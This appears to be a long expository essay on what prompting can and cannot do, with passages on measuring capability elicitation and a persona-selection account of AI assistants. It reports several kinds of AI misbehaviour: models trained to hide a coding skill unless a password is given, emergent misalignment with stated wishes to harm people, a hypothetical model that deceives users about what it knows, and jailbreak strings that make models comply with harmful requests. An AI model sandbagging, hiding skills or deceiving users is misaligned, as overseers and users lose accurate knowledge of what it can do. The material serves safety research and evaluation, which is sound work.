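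Much of the contradiction comes from different assumptions about who chose the weights. In the theorems that favour prompting, a mathematician designs the weights so that prompts will work well, before anyone names a task. Most of the theorems about limits start from weights that somebody else has already chosen. There can be one network that prompts can adapt to any task, even if prompts can't do this with the network a business is renting.

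### Prompting a coin predictor

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that predict coin flips, because they could calculate the best possible predictions for coins and compare the networks' predictions with them. They trained the networks on sequences of 100 flips, each from a new coin whose bias (probability of heads) was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

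A network that learns to predict such data well behaves like a Bayesian predictor. It averages over all the coins it might be facing, as in the latent-concept account of in-context learning. For these coins the average has a simple form. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

A prompt for this network is a run of flips placed before the real ones. Suppose we want the network to predict as it would for a coin with a known bias of 0.2. After a prompt with 2 heads in 10 flips, its predicted probability of heads is (2 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.25. With 20 heads in 100 flips, it is 21/102, or about 0.206, and longer prompts with the same share of heads bring it closer to 0.2.

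The prompt has to make the network confident as well as correct. After three tails, the network predicts heads with a probability of exactly 0.2, but a single head then raises the prediction to 0.33. After the prompt with 20 heads in 100 flips, one more head raises it only to 0.214. A predictor built for a coin of known bias wouldn't change its prediction at all.

Genewein and colleagues sketch a proof of the general case. For any single target task that had some probability in training, a long enough prompt of ordinary tokens can bring an ideal predictor arbitrarily close to the best possible performance. They call this optimal prompting.

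### Why two coins are harder than one

Now suppose somebody secretly picks one of two coins with equal probability and uses it for the whole sequence. One coin lands heads with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8. The best predictor starts by giving heads a probability of 0.5 and soon moves close to 0.2 or 0.8. After 8 heads in 10 flips, the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin are 4,096 to 1.

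No run of flips can prepare the trained network for this task. Its beliefs about the bias form a single hump, which peaks at the share of heads so far and gets narrower with every flip. A prompt of mostly tails puts the hump near 0.2 and all but rules out 0.8. A balanced prompt puts it at 0.5, which is the bias of neither coin. The formula gives these probabilities of heads:

| Predictor | Before any real flips | After 1 head | After 8 heads in 10 flips |
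|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible for the two coins | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Trained predictor, no prompt | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Trained predictor, prompt with 5 heads in 10 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Trained predictor, prompt with 50 heads in 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The balanced prompts do worse than no prompt, and the longer one does worst, because it makes the network more certain that the coin is fair.

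This limit depends on the training data. Genewein and colleagues point out that if training had included only coins with biases below one third or above two thirds, a balanced prompt would have left both groups possible. They regard such cases as rare and somewhat artificial.

They also describe a second limit, on substantially new tasks, which require behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the training mixture. Predicting a sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails would be such a task. The formula uses only the number of heads, so after a thousand alternating flips it still gives heads a probability of 0.5. A coin whose exact bias never came up in training is not a substantially new task, because the network can already predict coins of every bias.

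### Soft prompts and changes to the weights

The shop writes hard prompts, which consist of ordinary tokens. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that needn't correspond to any text. Engineers train these vectors on examples of the task while keeping the model's weights fixed.

Genewein and colleagues compared hard and soft prompts, each six positions long, on a small transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one item at a time and keeps a running memory. None of the 64 possible hard prompts was optimal for the coin with a bias of 0.2. That was to be expected, since the nearest starting predictions a six-flip prompt can give an ideal predictor are 0.125 and 0.25. Soft prompts of the same length made both networks optimal.

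On the two-coin task, no prompt of either kind reached the best possible performance, even when the soft prompts had 25 vectors. Training all the weights did reach it, and so did LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights. The researchers applied LoRA only to the transformer. This is the study's clearest evidence that changing weights can do something prompting can't, although it comes from tiny networks and one kind of data.

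Another of their experiments is harder to explain on the trigger view. They trained soft prompts for a transformer with random weights, and it predicted flips of coins with unknown bias almost as well as possible. Its predictions soon got worse beyond 50 flips, the length of the sequences used to train the prompt. The network had no trained skills for the prompt to trigger. Its design still mattered, because soft prompts had very little effect on an untrained LSTM. Soft prompts also hold far more information than text of the same length. A soft prompt of six vectors contains 768 adjustable numbers, while six coin flips amount to six bits.

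### What a prefix does to attention

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, studied how the attention mechanism limits prompting. They covered ordinary prompts, soft prompts and prefix-tuning, which trains extra vectors for every attention layer, not just the input. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, had ranked ordinary prompts as the least expressive of the three and prefix-tuning as the most.

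If a prefix takes a share $\alpha$ of a head's attention, the head's new output is

$$o' = (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha\,p$$

where $o$ is the output without the prefix and $p$ is the average of the prefix's own values. Suppose a head gives "charged" a score of 3 and "twice" a score of 1, so that they get 75% and 25% of its attention. A prefix with a score of 4 lowers these shares to 37.5% and 12.5%, but "charged" still gets three times as much as "twice". No prefix can change that ratio, whereas new weights could reverse it.

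Petrov and colleagues conclude that all these methods are strictly less expressive than training the whole network. They propose a mechanism for the trigger view, in which a prefix can elicit skills the model already has, or get it to use a mixture of the tasks it learned in pretraining, but "may not be able to learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns".

The ratio is fixed only within one layer. By the second layer, the vectors for "charged" and "twice" already contain information from the prefix, so the prefix also changes their keys, and the ratio can change. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that prefixes significantly alter attention patterns in large language models, but that prefix-tuning still performs badly on these models.

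They blame the size of $\alpha$. A long prefix takes most of the attention from a short input, so the model responds less to the input. A short prefix has little effect when the input is long. When they moved the prefix's contribution outside the attention calculation, performance rose by an average of 29.4 percentage points over ordinary prefix-tuning in six tests with few training examples. The gain fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they also replaced the prefix with a more flexible trainable component.

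### Networks built to be prompted

The theorems in favour of prompting are about networks that mathematicians designed for the purpose. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023), Wang, Chauhan and colleagues prove that for any margin of error, there is a transformer that soft prompts can make approximate every function whose outputs don't change too sharply when its inputs change.

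The proof first rounds inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions. With one input and one output, each rounded to ten values, there are $10^{10}$ functions. The proof then assigns each function its own prompt and constructs a network that contains all of them, so the prompt selects which one the network computes.

The same paper also proves limits for networks not designed this way. For a single-layer transformer that meets some mild conditions, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues construct small sets of examples that no prompt of any length can make it reproduce. Petrov and his co-authors have also published on both what prompts can do and what they can't. A year after their paper on limits, they published *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024).

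*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that a single transformer of finite size can compute any function that a computer program can, if it gets the right prompt. There are infinitely many such functions, so the network can't store an answer for each one, as the jukebox does, and the prompt has to contain a program.

The programs use a simple language of their own. They read and write 0s and 1s on two tapes, move along the tapes and jump between instructions. A simplified example is:

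```
0  if the cell holds 1, go to line 3
1  write 1
2  if the cell holds 1, go to line 4
3  write 0
4  stop
```

This program turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. If line 3 is changed to "write 1", the program always produces a 1. Changing one line changes the corresponding part of the behaviour, as moving a hole in a piano roll does.

The network carries out such a program by writing each step into its output and reading this record to work out what is on the tapes and which instruction comes next. A computation that takes $t$ steps on an ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, needs at most roughly $t \log t$ written steps. A separate procedure then extracts the answer. Qiu and colleagues stress that the intermediate steps are necessary. Without them, transformers can't even tell whether an arbitrarily long row of bits contains an odd number of 1s.

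The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and hardmax, an idealised form of attention in which the highest-scoring token gets all the attention. Qiu and colleagues constructed the weights directly rather than training the network on text. Their theorem shows that the specification view is coherent, since a network with fixed weights can be a general-purpose interpreter of its prompts, but it is no evidence that training on human writing produces such an interpreter.

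### Limits on prompts made of ordinary text

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, study ordinary text prompts for networks with standard attention. They define a task as a finite list of questions with required answers, and a single prompt must work for all the questions. They judge a prompt by the probability the network gives to the exact answers. Most of their results also limit the prompt's length to a polynomial in the length of the longest answer, such as its square.

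Short prompts cannot make a model do some tasks, because there are far more possible answers than prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ prompts of ten tokens and $10^{500}$ answers of a hundred tokens. If the network always picks its most probable token, each prompt leads to one answer to a given question, so ten-token prompts cannot produce most of these answers. This holds for every network, though nearly all of the answers it rules out are gibberish.

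A longer prompt cannot always make a fixed model give the desired answers. Yu and colleagues prove that, for some sets of questions, every standard transformer has at least one set of answers that no prompt of polynomial length can make it produce with the required accuracy. Their proof uses two questions to which the network's outputs become more alike as the prompt grows.

The reason is similar to the trade-off that Wang and Chen's group found for prefixes. If the prompt is much shorter than the answer, its effect fades as the answer goes on, and for long enough answers it hardly changes the average error per token. If the prompt is much longer than the question and answer, the question has hardly any effect, so the network gives nearly the same answer to all questions that have the same length and end in the same token. If eight such questions have eight different correct answers, the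 network does no better than picking one of the eight at random. Prompts whose length is proportional to that of the answer can avoid both problems, but the proof covers only certain networks and tasks.

These results apply to "long enough" texts, which for a real network could mean very long ones. Suppose the highest attention score a network can give is a million times the lowest. One prompt token with the highest score would still get 91% of the attention against 100,000 tokens with the lowest. So the theorems don't show that the shop's three-sentence rule will fade during an ordinary conversation.

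Yu and colleagues ran a small test with 90 problems from a mathematics competition. The short prompt asked for a strict step-by-step proof, the medium prompt was a hint for the problem at hand, and the long prompt contained the hints for all 90 problems. The models solved these numbers of problems on the first attempt:

| Model | No prompt | Short prompt | One hint | All 90 hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
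| Qwen-7B | 12 | 12 | 42 | 30 |
| Qwen-14B | 19 | 19 | 72 | 61 |
| LLaMA-70B | 30 | 30 | 75 | 59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59 | 59 | 84 | 77 |

The researchers made the hints by condensing the answers, so it isn't surprising that they helped. Comparing one hint with 90 is more informative. Models did worse with 90 hints than with one, and sometimes followed a hint for a different problem. But they still did much better than with no prompt, which means that they often found the right hint.

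Even when a good prompt exists, it may be hard to find. Yu and colleagues prove that finding the best hard prompt of polynomial length is NP-hard. Their proof starts from a well-known type of logic puzzle, in which the solver must satisfy many conditions such as "A or B or not C" at once. For each puzzle, they construct a network and a single question so that the puzzle's solution can be read from any successful prompt. A method that always found the best prompt quickly would therefore solve all these puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

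NP-hardness describes the worst case. The proof uses networks built only to encode puzzles, and Yu and colleagues say the result doesn't extend to practical methods for finding a fairly good prompt. The shop can still improve its prompt by trial and error, but it has no general method for showing that no better prompt exists.

### Fitting the results together

The theorems differ in what they hold fixed:

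| Result | What is fixed | What may vary | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | An ideal predictor for known training data | The prompt, at any length | Prompts can make it optimal for one task from training, but often not for a mixture or a substantially new task |
| Petrov and colleagues (2023) | The weights of one attention layer | The prefix | The ratios of attention among the other tokens stay the same |
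| Wang, Chauhan and colleagues | A network designed for a class of functions and a margin of error | The soft prompt | Some prompt approximates each function in the class |
| Qiu and colleagues | A network designed to run programs, with exact arithmetic | The prompt and the number of written steps | Some prompt computes each computable function |
| Yu and colleagues | Any network with standard attention | The hard prompt, up to a polynomial length | Some tasks are out of reach, and the best prompt can be hard to find |

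The last two rows are the hardest to reconcile. Yu and colleagues say there is no conflict because the Turing-complete transformer is a special construction. That can't be the whole explanation, since their impossibility theorem covers every network with standard attention, including specially constructed ones. Two other differences seem to matter more. With hardmax attention, a relevant token gets all the attention however many other tokens there are, so a long prompt doesn't draw attention away from the question. The Turing-complete network can also write as many intermediate steps as it needs, whereas Yu and colleagues require the exact answer immediately.

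### How far the theorems apply to deployed models

To apply the coin results to a commercial model, we would need to know which tasks its training data covered. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that at this scale the training distribution is known only implicitly, so it is hard to say which tasks are substantially new. For example, translating Kalamang from a grammar book may be close enough to other translation for a model to manage it, even though the task looks new.

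Examples in a prompt can't raise a prior probability of zero, but they can overcome the low prior of a task that was rare in training. If an ideal predictor gives a task a prior of one in a billion, and each example multiplies the odds by 1.8, as in the earlier case of sentiment labels, the task is more likely than not after 36 examples.

Prompts in ordinary language can also describe a situation, which prompts to the coin networks can't do because those networks have only two symbols, one for each result of a flip. A shop, for example, can write "The customer is either a private buyer or a trade buyer, so don't assume which until you have some evidence." Genewein and colleagues show that a predictor could be prompted into any mixture of coins if it treated the prompt as a program for computing that mixture. They call the construction very artificial, and it doesn't match how developers train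 language models. Still, a model that understands descriptions has some of the same ability, so the two-coin result probably doesn't apply to it directly.

Post-training weakens the connection further. The Bayesian account describes networks that learned only to predict their training data, whereas reinforcement learning rewards outputs that score well. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, which gives them one of the things the Turing-complete network needs. But their weights come from training, so only testing can show whether they can carry out a particular long program from a prompt.

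## What it means for a capacity to be already in the weights

A successful prompt shows what a model can do with that prompt. The trigger view adds that the model had the capacity before anyone wrote the prompt. To test that claim, we need to know when a model has a capacity it isn't showing.

### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how she uses it on a particular occasion. A speaker who garbles a sentence because she is tired still knows the grammar. In "Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons" (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines, which can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure.

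Psychologists who study children call such reasons task demands. A child may, for example, know the answer but not understand the question. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and no post-training. They tested four abilities, each in a more and a less demanding way. To test word prediction, they both asked the model which word was most likely to come next in a text and, as the less demanding test, read off the probability it gave to the right word.

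Models generally scored lower on the more demanding tests, and the gap tended to be wider for smaller models. The link with size was statistically significant for three of the four abilities. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points in its training, and its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding tests.

A less demanding test can also overstate a model's ability. One of their problems says that a chair and a coat together cost $13 and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but many people answer $3. In the less demanding version, a model passes if it gives "$1.50" a higher probability than "$3". On problems of this kind, small models gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but they gave a much higher probability to odd answers that were neither. Such a model can pass the test without being able to solve the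 problem. Shah and colleagues make a similar point about prompting, where a model's general tendency to say yes can look like an ability.

### Succeeding if it tried

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply the philosophy of human abilities to language models. They identify a model with the function its weights compute, and treat the system prompt and the scaffold as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where an expert examines vases. They consider this choice largely conventional, and accept that a sufficiently complex scaffold can create a new model.

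Harding and Sharadin suggest that most practitioners assume a model can do something if it does it reliably under some background conditions. They reject this because reliable success can be a coincidence. For example, someone may seem able to tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries when he has only memorised the answers for those particular vases. On their conditional analysis, a model has a capability if it "would reliably succeed" when it "tried".

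The hardest part is deciding which prompts make a model try. Asking is not always enough, because a network that has only been pretrained may just continue the shop's list of rules, and a safety-trained model may refuse a request it could easily carry out. Neither response shows that the model lacks the capability. But we can't say that a model tries whenever the prompt gets the best results, because that would make the analysis nearly the same as the one Harding and Sharadin reject.

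We need to be able to tell whether a model tried a task separately from whether it succeeded, and its mistakes can help. Suppose someone asks for the word "refund" in ROT13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The right answer is "ershaq". A model that writes "ershar" probably tried and slipped on the last letter, whereas one that writes a paragraph about the history of ciphers has done a different task.

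The condition also excludes some successes. If the prompt is "Repeat after me: ershaq", the model produces the right letters, but it is trying to copy them, so its success is not evidence that it can encode text in ROT13.

### The triviality objection

Without some such condition, too many capacities would count as being in the weights. Harding and Sharadin define a prompting strategy as any function that turns a test question into an input for the model. One such function could add two numbers and ask the model to repeat the total. If success under any strategy were enough, every model that can copy text would count as able to add and to translate Kalamang.

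The objection holds even when the prompt doesn't contain the answer. A new laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but we wouldn't say those programs are already on it. If "already in the weights" meant "some prompt produces it", every computable function would already be in the weights of the Turing-complete network that Qiu and colleagues constructed. The trigger view would then be true of that network by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about what the prompts contribute.

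Aristotle distinguished two senses in which someone can be able to know grammar. A person who hasn't studied it can learn it, and a person who has studied it can use it whenever she likes. A new laptop is able to run the payroll in the first sense. The trigger view has to mean the second sense, because otherwise it is only the claim that a prompt can't make a model do what the model is unable to do.

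One possible reply is to require that the model succeed reliably. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that ignores its input and picks every token at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would produce the right three-token answer on average once in $10^{15}$ attempts. It therefore has some chance of answering any question, but it has no interesting capacities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) formalises the requirement with two thresholds for a model's probability of solving a problem. If the probability is below the lower threshold, which is close to zero, the problem is out of reach. If it is above the higher threshold, $\delta$, the model can solve the problem reliably. Problems in between are at the frontier of what the model is learning.

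Such thresholds exclude lucky guesses, but they can make an old ability look new. Suppose a calculation takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 80% of the time. It will complete the calculation correctly about 11% of the time. If training raises per-step accuracy to 98%, it will succeed about 82% of the time. If the threshold $\delta$ is 50%, the training seems to have created a capacity, although the model could already perform every step. Requiring reliability also doesn't answer the triviality objection, because a model can copy an answer from its prompt with perfect reliability.

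### Which prompts should count?

Another reply is to restrict the prompts. Let $Q$ be the questions that make up a task and $S$ the set of prompts we allow. As before, $q(s,u,\theta)$ is the probability of an acceptable reply to the question $u$, given the prompt $s$ and the weights $\theta$. We could then say that the capacity is in the weights if

$$\max_{s \in S}\;\min_{u \in Q}\; q(s,u,\theta) \ge \delta$$

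The formula requires at least one allowed prompt that works reliably for every question. This rules out using a separate prompt for each question, and therefore the trick of adding the numbers first. But if $S$ contains every possible prompt, the laptop problem remains.

The simplest restriction is a limit on prompt length, which would exclude the Kalamang grammar book and most programs. But short prompts can contain a lot of information. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 166 bits. Long prompts can contain very little that the model needs, as when the shop uses two pages to explain billing disputes to a model that already recognises them.

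We could instead allow only natural prompts, the kind an ordinary user might write. This restriction is sensible for predicting what the shop's customers will see, but it gives the wrong result for a model trained to write good code only after a meaningless password. The skill is in the weights, but no natural prompt reveals it. The restriction would also wrongly count knowledge of Kalamang as already in the weights, because the grammar book is in natural English, even though most of what the model learns from it wasn't there before.

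A third restriction limits how much information about the right answers the prompt can contain. It is the most promising of these because it addresses the laptop problem directly. Someone had to supply the payroll program, so it wasn't already on the laptop.

### A familiar cipher and a random one

A substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, according to a table. Here are two:

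```
plain    abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz
ROT13    nopqrstuvwxyzabcdefghijklm
random   ktwfmqazerbyhudxoiplvcgnsj
```

To get "refund" in ROT13, a user only has to name the cipher, because a model trained on a lot of internet text has probably seen it described many times. To get it in the random cipher, where it becomes "imqvuf", the user has to include the table in the prompt. There are 26! ways to order the alphabet, or about $4 \times 10^{26}$, so a table drawn at random contains

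$$\log_2(26!) \approx 88.4 \text{ bits}$$

Like the labels that Pan and colleagues assigned at random, a table that someone draws at random after training can't be in the weights. Without the prompt, a model would have one chance in $4 \times 10^{26}$ of guessing the whole table.

In both cases, a capable model uses trained abilities to separate the word into letters, find each replacement and write the replacements in order. But the request for ROT13 retrieves a mapping stored in the weights, while the random table supplies the mapping in the prompt. If the user swaps the table's replacements for "e" and "r", a model that follows the table will write "miqvuf".

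The number of bits a prompt supplies depends on the model's prior probabilities as well as on the prompt's text. If the model assigns a probability of one in a thousand to a cipher request meaning ROT13, the name supplies about 10 bits. A table that begins "qwertyuiop" and continues along the rows of a keyboard looks as irregular as the random one, but a model that has learned the keyboard layout could produce it from the words "keyboard order".

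We also have to count only the information that is about the task. A random 19-letter password contains about 89 bits, slightly more than the random table. But if the password unlocks a hidden skill at writing code, none of those bits are information about how to write code.

*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) describes a case in which researchers found that a model could decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter by the same amount, but had trouble encoding it. A model that knows what ROT13 is may therefore be able to use it in only one direction. A test of the random table also needs more than one word, because encoding "refund" correctly depends on only six of the table's letters, or about 27 of its 88 bits.

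On this account, as on Khalidi's, "already in the weights" is a matter of degree, though he wouldn't measure it in bits.

### Measuring elicitation against teaching

Elicitation means getting a model to show a capacity that it has but doesn't show by default. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) proposes a way to distinguish elicitation from teaching when developers fine-tune a model (train it further on examples of a task). The method measures how many bits of information about the task the model takes from those examples.

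Before training on each example, the model predicts its answer. If it gives the right answer a probability of one quarter, the answer costs 2 bits, and if it is certain of the right answer, the cost is zero. The researchers add up these costs and subtract what the same number of new answers would cost the finished model:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

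EDL stands for excess description length. The term $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the number of bits needed to encode $y_i$, the answer to the $i$th question, $x_i$, using a model trained only on the earlier examples. The last term is the number of examples, $n$, times the average number of bits needed to encode a new answer using the finished model, $\theta^*$.

In the cipher example, suppose an ideal learner sees each letter of the alphabet once with its replacement. If the cipher must be one of the 25 shifts, the first pair takes 4.6 bits to encode and determines the rest, so the EDL is 4.6 bits. With a random table, the first pair takes 4.7 bits and leaves 25! possibilities. The learner needs more bits for every remaining letter except the last, and the EDL is 88.4 bits. If each letter gets a new random replacement every time it appears, there is nothing to learn. Each replacement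 takes 4.7 bits to encode both before and after training, so the EDL is zero.

Donoway and colleagues mostly develop the theory but preview experiments on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each example adds less information than the one before in elicitation, but in teaching the amount per example can rise at first, because the model has to acquire several parts of a skill before it can use any of them well.

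They also trained small additions to the weights instead of the whole network. These additions began to perform worse than full training at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter when the task was elicitation, and above 1 bit when it was teaching. In another experiment, they taught models a skill in advance, such as multiplication, which turned a later task from teaching into elicitation and cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is the best evidence that the measure tracks a real difference, because the researchers had put the skill in the weights themselves and so knew it was there.

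*Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper that uses the same measure, reports that a few bits from a single example can often unlock much of a model's best performance. Donoway and colleagues explain this by arguing that one yes-or-no label can provide many bits about which rule applies. This is true when the label is surprising. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", seeing a "yes" identifies the rule and provides 10 bits. But the learner should expect a "no" nearly every time, and on average a yes-or-no label can't provide more than one bit. A model that learns a task from one short example must therefore have started with few possibilities to choose between, or happened to get an unusually informative example.

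*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from 2025, counts trained parameters instead of bits. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from fine-tuning the whole model, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If each parameter has 16 bits, 100 of them can store at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text, which is very little room for a new reasoning skill.

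Some of that improvement may come from learning the test's format rather than gaining skill. A pretrained model may already encode an answer but fail to give it in the form the test requires, and Donoway and colleagues point out that models learn a format quickly. They recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. Their measure also depends on the training method, and so far they have developed it only for supervised fine-tuning. One could calculate the same sum while adding examples to a prompt and keeping the weights fixed, but the thresholds they found for fine-tuning might not apply.

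Removing the correct answers is another way to test how much examples teach a model. *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* describes a method in which a pretrained model labels some data itself, uses those labels as examples for the next round and keeps its answers logically consistent. With about 2,000 examples, fine-tuning on these labels recovered 91 to 99% of the improvement from fine-tuning on correct ones, so the correct labels added little that the model couldn't supply. With about 30,000, the correct labels improved the model more than its own did, which suggests that the larger set had begun to teach it something.

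How much correct labels help also depends on the task. When the same researchers put examples in a prompt, random labels did about as well as correct ones on a dataset of instructions and responses. On school mathematics problems, accuracy with random labels stopped rising at about 61%, while correct labels raised it to about 68%. A prompt can therefore draw most of a model's performance from capacities already in the weights and still teach the model something new.

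### Discovering capacities by prompting

Holtzman and Tan argue that prompting is the main way researchers have discovered what language models can do. Their best example is the instruction "let's think step by step", which improved models' scores on mathematical problems. They compare prompting to studying an unfamiliar organism through its behaviour, and distinguish this from trying wordings until a benchmark score goes up. They count a behaviour as a discovery if it seemed unlikely given earlier models but researchers can reproduce it reliably once they have found it.

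"Discover" fits this example. The instruction contains no mathematics and is the same for every problem, so the steps the model writes must come from its training and from the problem itself. The instruction also gives the model more computation, as written steps did for the Turing-complete network. But "discover" doesn't suit every successful prompt. If a researcher pastes in a random cipher table, she discovers that the model can follow tables, but the cipher itself comes from her prompt.

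Prompting can also miss capacities that a model certainly has. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper, describes models that researchers trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers then tried to recover the skill without the password. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but when the skill was writing code and the models had been trained to hide it with a new method, only fine-tuning recovered it.

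A tester who tried only ordinary prompts on those models would have concluded that they couldn't write good code. But when fine-tuning succeeds on a model whose history nobody knows, the training may have taught the skill rather than brought out one the model already had. The number of bits the training needed is some of the best evidence available about which happened.

### Elicitation in safety evaluations

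Before releasing a model, developers test whether it can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer systems. Weak prompting can make a model look safer than it is, and someone else may later find a better prompt or scaffold. Developers who sign the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must therefore use state-of-the-art elicitation when they evaluate their most capable models, with methods that match what people who want to misuse the model could realistically achieve.

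Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* similarly compares testers with attackers. If a model and its surroundings stay fixed, testers who are more capable than human attackers can set an upper limit on what those attackers will get from it. Scaffolds and training methods improve, so the developer has to repeat the tests. The developer can still respond to a dangerous result as long as nobody has stolen the model.

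This also restricts the set of allowed prompts, $S$, this time to whatever a determined attacker could find. That set suits a safety test better than one based on information, because an attack does the same harm whether it came from the weights or from the attacker's prompt. A long manual that anyone can download belongs in $S$, even if it teaches the model most of what it needs.

But testers still have to keep track of what their prompts supply. Suppose a tester pastes a working attack into the prompt and asks the model to rewrite it in another programming language. If the model succeeds, she has learned that it can translate code. To find out whether it can discover attacks, she has to leave the attack out and make every other part of the prompt and scaffold as helpful as she can.

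## Whether a system prompt creates a character or selects one

The shop's system prompt opens with "You are the support assistant of an online shop." That line doesn't describe a personality, but the assistant customers meet is patient and polite, and seems keen to help. According to the trigger view, applied to character, training gave the model many characters, and a prompt only affects which of them it plays.

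### Simulators and role play

The pseudonymous writer janus set out an influential version of this account in the 2022 essay "Simulators". To predict text, a network has to predict what the people in the text will say next, so it learns to imitate many kinds of people. janus called the network a simulator and attributed any goals to the characters it simulates, comparing the network itself to the laws of physics, which determine how things move but have no goals.

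Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds made a similar proposal in "Role play with large language models" (2023), using the game of twenty questions as an example. A chatbot claims to have thought of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers. But if the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, so it never settled on one. Shanahan and his co-authors think characters work the same way. The conversation so far is compatible with many characters, and each new sentence narrows the range.

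### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) named the idea and collected evidence for it in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training data. Post-training then elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. Chatbot users mostly interact with this character, so its traits are a good guide to what the chatbot will do.

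*R²A* (2026) turns this into a formula. Let $x$ be the task and conversation, $p$ a description of a persona, $z$ the persona the model adopts and $\tau$ its behaviour:

$$\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x, p) = \int q_\theta(z \mid x, p)\,P_\theta(\tau \mid x, z)\,dz$$

The first factor is the probability of adopting each persona, and the second is the probability that the persona behaves in a given way. The formula has the same form as the latent-concept account of in-context learning, with personas in place of tasks. The description $p$ appears only in the first factor, so it affects behaviour only through the choice of persona.

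Marks and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from how narrow training generalises. After researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, the models also expressed a wish to harm people, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The two behaviours have little in common as text, but somebody who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. In a similar experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that, after training on stories, the Assistant took on behaviours of the characters that most resembled it.

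They also point to behaviour that post-training is unlikely to have rewarded. When explaining why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used phrases such as "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model that ran a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver an order in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. These cases are weaker evidence, since any system that imitates human writing might produce such statements without representing a character.

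The third kind of evidence comes from features, which are patterns of activations associated with a concept. One team found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controlled emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Another team found directions for traits such as sycophancy, and showed that system prompts, examples and fine-tuning all shift a model along them. This suggests that prompts and fine-tuning can change a character through the same internal route. Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would overestimate how much post-training reuses existing features.

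Some model behaviour doesn't look like any character's. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect and then apologised. Meaningless strings of characters can also make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues treat these as failures to portray the Assistant well, as a drunk novelist might write a sober character badly. That is plausible for arithmetic. But if human-like behaviour supports the theory and inhuman behaviour is dismissed as poor portrayal, very little could count against it. They do say that text serving some purpose other than portraying a character would count against it.

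They leave open how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant's traits explain. At one extreme, the model has alien goals of its own and hides them behind the Assistant character. At the other, it has no goals and runs the character as an operating system runs a program. In between, it might have learned a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a character who lies, or to switch, whenever the subject comes up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The switch would deceive the user even though no character had lied.

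### Inoculation prompting

The selection account predicts that the same training example will change a model differently depending on what the prompt asked for. Suppose a model assigns a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious. Suppose also that a malicious assistant puts a security hole in half the programs it writes, and a well-meaning one in 0.5% of them. One insecure program then multiplies the odds of malice by 100, which raises the probability of malice to about 50%. But if the user asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would write it, so the example is no evidence of malice and the probability stays at 1%.

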